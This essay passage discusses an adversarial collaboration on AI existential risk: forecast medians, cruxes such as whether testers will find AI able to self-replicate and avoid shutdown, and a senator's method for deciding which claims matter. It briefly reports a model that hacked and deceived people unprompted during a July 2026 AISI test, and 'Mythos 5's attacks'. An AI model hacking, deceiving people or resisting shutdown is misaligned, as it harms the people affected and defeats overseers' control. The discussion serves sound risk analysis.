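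Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. The sceptics had little to do with that drop. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, three of them because politicians and the public had begun to take notice after the release of GPT-4, they said.

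Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result. Both sides also thought AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The median probability was 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. They agreed on something close to the first premise of the argument for catastrophe and disagreed mostly about the second. The sceptics doubted that AI would develop goals that required killing everyone, and they thought killing everyone would be very hard.

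The gap also depended on the period considered. The median sceptic gave 30% and the median concerned participant 40% when asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of disasters, including a halving of the population. Cappelen and colleagues look even further ahead, so some of these sceptics could accept their conclusion and still think the risk this century is tiny.

The participants also looked for cruxes, which in this study were questions about the near future whose answers would change people's estimates. The best one for bringing the two sides together was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by the end of 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues work through the answers of Yael and a sceptic they call Blake:

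| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance that testers find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

If the testers find the abilities, Blake and Yael will disagree more than before, because Yael will become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. They will come closer only if nothing turns up. With a compromise figure of 22% for the chance of a positive finding, the expected gap is:

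(0.22 × 30.3) + (0.78 × 19.2) ≈ 21.6 points

So the best crux they found would close only about 5% of the gap.

A low score doesn't mean that nobody would learn from the answer, since Yael would change her estimate considerably either way. A person who expected new evidence to lower her estimate on average should have lowered it already. If Blake and Yael agreed about how likely the finding was, the expected gap afterwards would equal the gap now. The expected gap is slightly smaller only because Blake thinks the finding less likely than Yael does.

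Some cruxes revealed disagreements about whom to trust. Most of the concerned participants would be much less worried if three of five named alignment researchers halved their own estimates of the risk, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered wouldn't change their estimates at all. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* also reports that the concerned group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, while the sceptics wanted real demonstrations of danger. *Why can't anyone agree on how dangerous AI will be?* (2024), Best of AI's summary of a Vox article, says the two sides differed over the burden of proof itself. Splitting the burden by premise doesn't remove that difference, because people can agree on which premise matters and still disagree about what counts as support for it.

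Most of the cruxes resolve in 2030. The attack during AISI's test in July 2026 is relevant to the crux about METR, because a model hacked and deceived people without being told to. But AISI stopped the runs, so the incident doesn't show that AI can avoid being shut down. The crux's wording may also make it hard to resolve. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on LessWrong asked whether an AI could meet the condition by renting space from several cloud companies and copying itself there, or whether it would have to break into secure private data centres, which is much harder.

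According to The You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a September 2025 follow-up to the institute's earlier tournament found that experts and superforecasters had both badly underestimated how fast AI would progress. The superforecasters had given only a 9.7% chance to test results that AI later achieved. That is a reason to trust their longer timelines less. It is weaker evidence against their low estimates of extinction risk, because they may have been wrong about the speed of progress and still be right that AI won't kill everyone.

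### Dividing the burden in practice

People can agree on what to do even if their estimates differ. One sceptic in the study thought governments should respond to a 1% chance that most of humanity dies in the same way as to a 25% chance.

Suppose a senator has to vote on two bills. The first would require outside audits of frontier models, and she would support it if the risk of an AI catastrophe were above 0.1%. The second would halt the training of larger models for two years, and she would support it only if the risk were above 5%. She currently puts the risk at 2%, so she plans to vote for the audits and against the halt. A sceptic then tells her that AI is just a tool, and an advocate tells her that AI is moving too fast. Both claims are vague, and she can deal with them in four steps.

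The first step is to restate each claim in the specific ways it could be meant and ask the speaker which versions they accept. The sceptic may mean that AI will never pursue goals nobody gave it, or that people are responsible for whatever AI does. The advocate may mean that AI could go from human ability to far beyond it within months, or that legislatures take years to pass laws.

**2. The next step is to find the premise each version bears on.** The sceptic's first version supports the alignment story, so it counts against the premise that powerful AI will destroy humanity. His second is about blame and doesn't bear on the probability of a catastrophe. The advocate's first version is that there will be no time for trial and error, which counts against both alignment and oversight. LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree mainly about this point. The advocate's second version makes a timely ban less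 likely.

**3. What would change the speaker's mind?** The sceptic might say he would give up his first version if AI systems repeatedly did harmful things that nobody asked for. Mythos 5's attacks look like such a case, so he must now explain why they don't count. The advocate might say she would give up hers if AI matched the best human researchers for two years without a sudden leap in ability. The senator should write both answers down so that nobody can change them later.

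**4. There is no reason to continue if no version would alter the decision.** One superforecaster in the study, called Flint, thought it 75% likely that a robot would be able to assemble a complicated model car by 2030, but put the risk of catastrophe at 1.1% whether or not it could. Arguing about the robot would therefore not change Flint's mind about the risk.

The senator can apply the same test to her votes. If the sceptic's first version is true, she thinks the risk falls to 0.5%, because people could still use AI to cause a catastrophe. She would still vote for the audits and against the halt, so she doesn't need to refute his claim. If the advocate is right about slow legislatures, the risk rises to 3% and the senator's votes stay the same. If the advocate is right about a leap within months, the risk rises to 8% and the senator should support the halt. Only this last version would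 change a vote, so it is the one worth pursuing, and the burden is on the advocate to provide evidence for it.

The answer would be different if the audits were so expensive that the senator wouldn't support them unless the risk was at least 1%. The sceptic's first version could then change her vote, so she would have to find out whether it was true.
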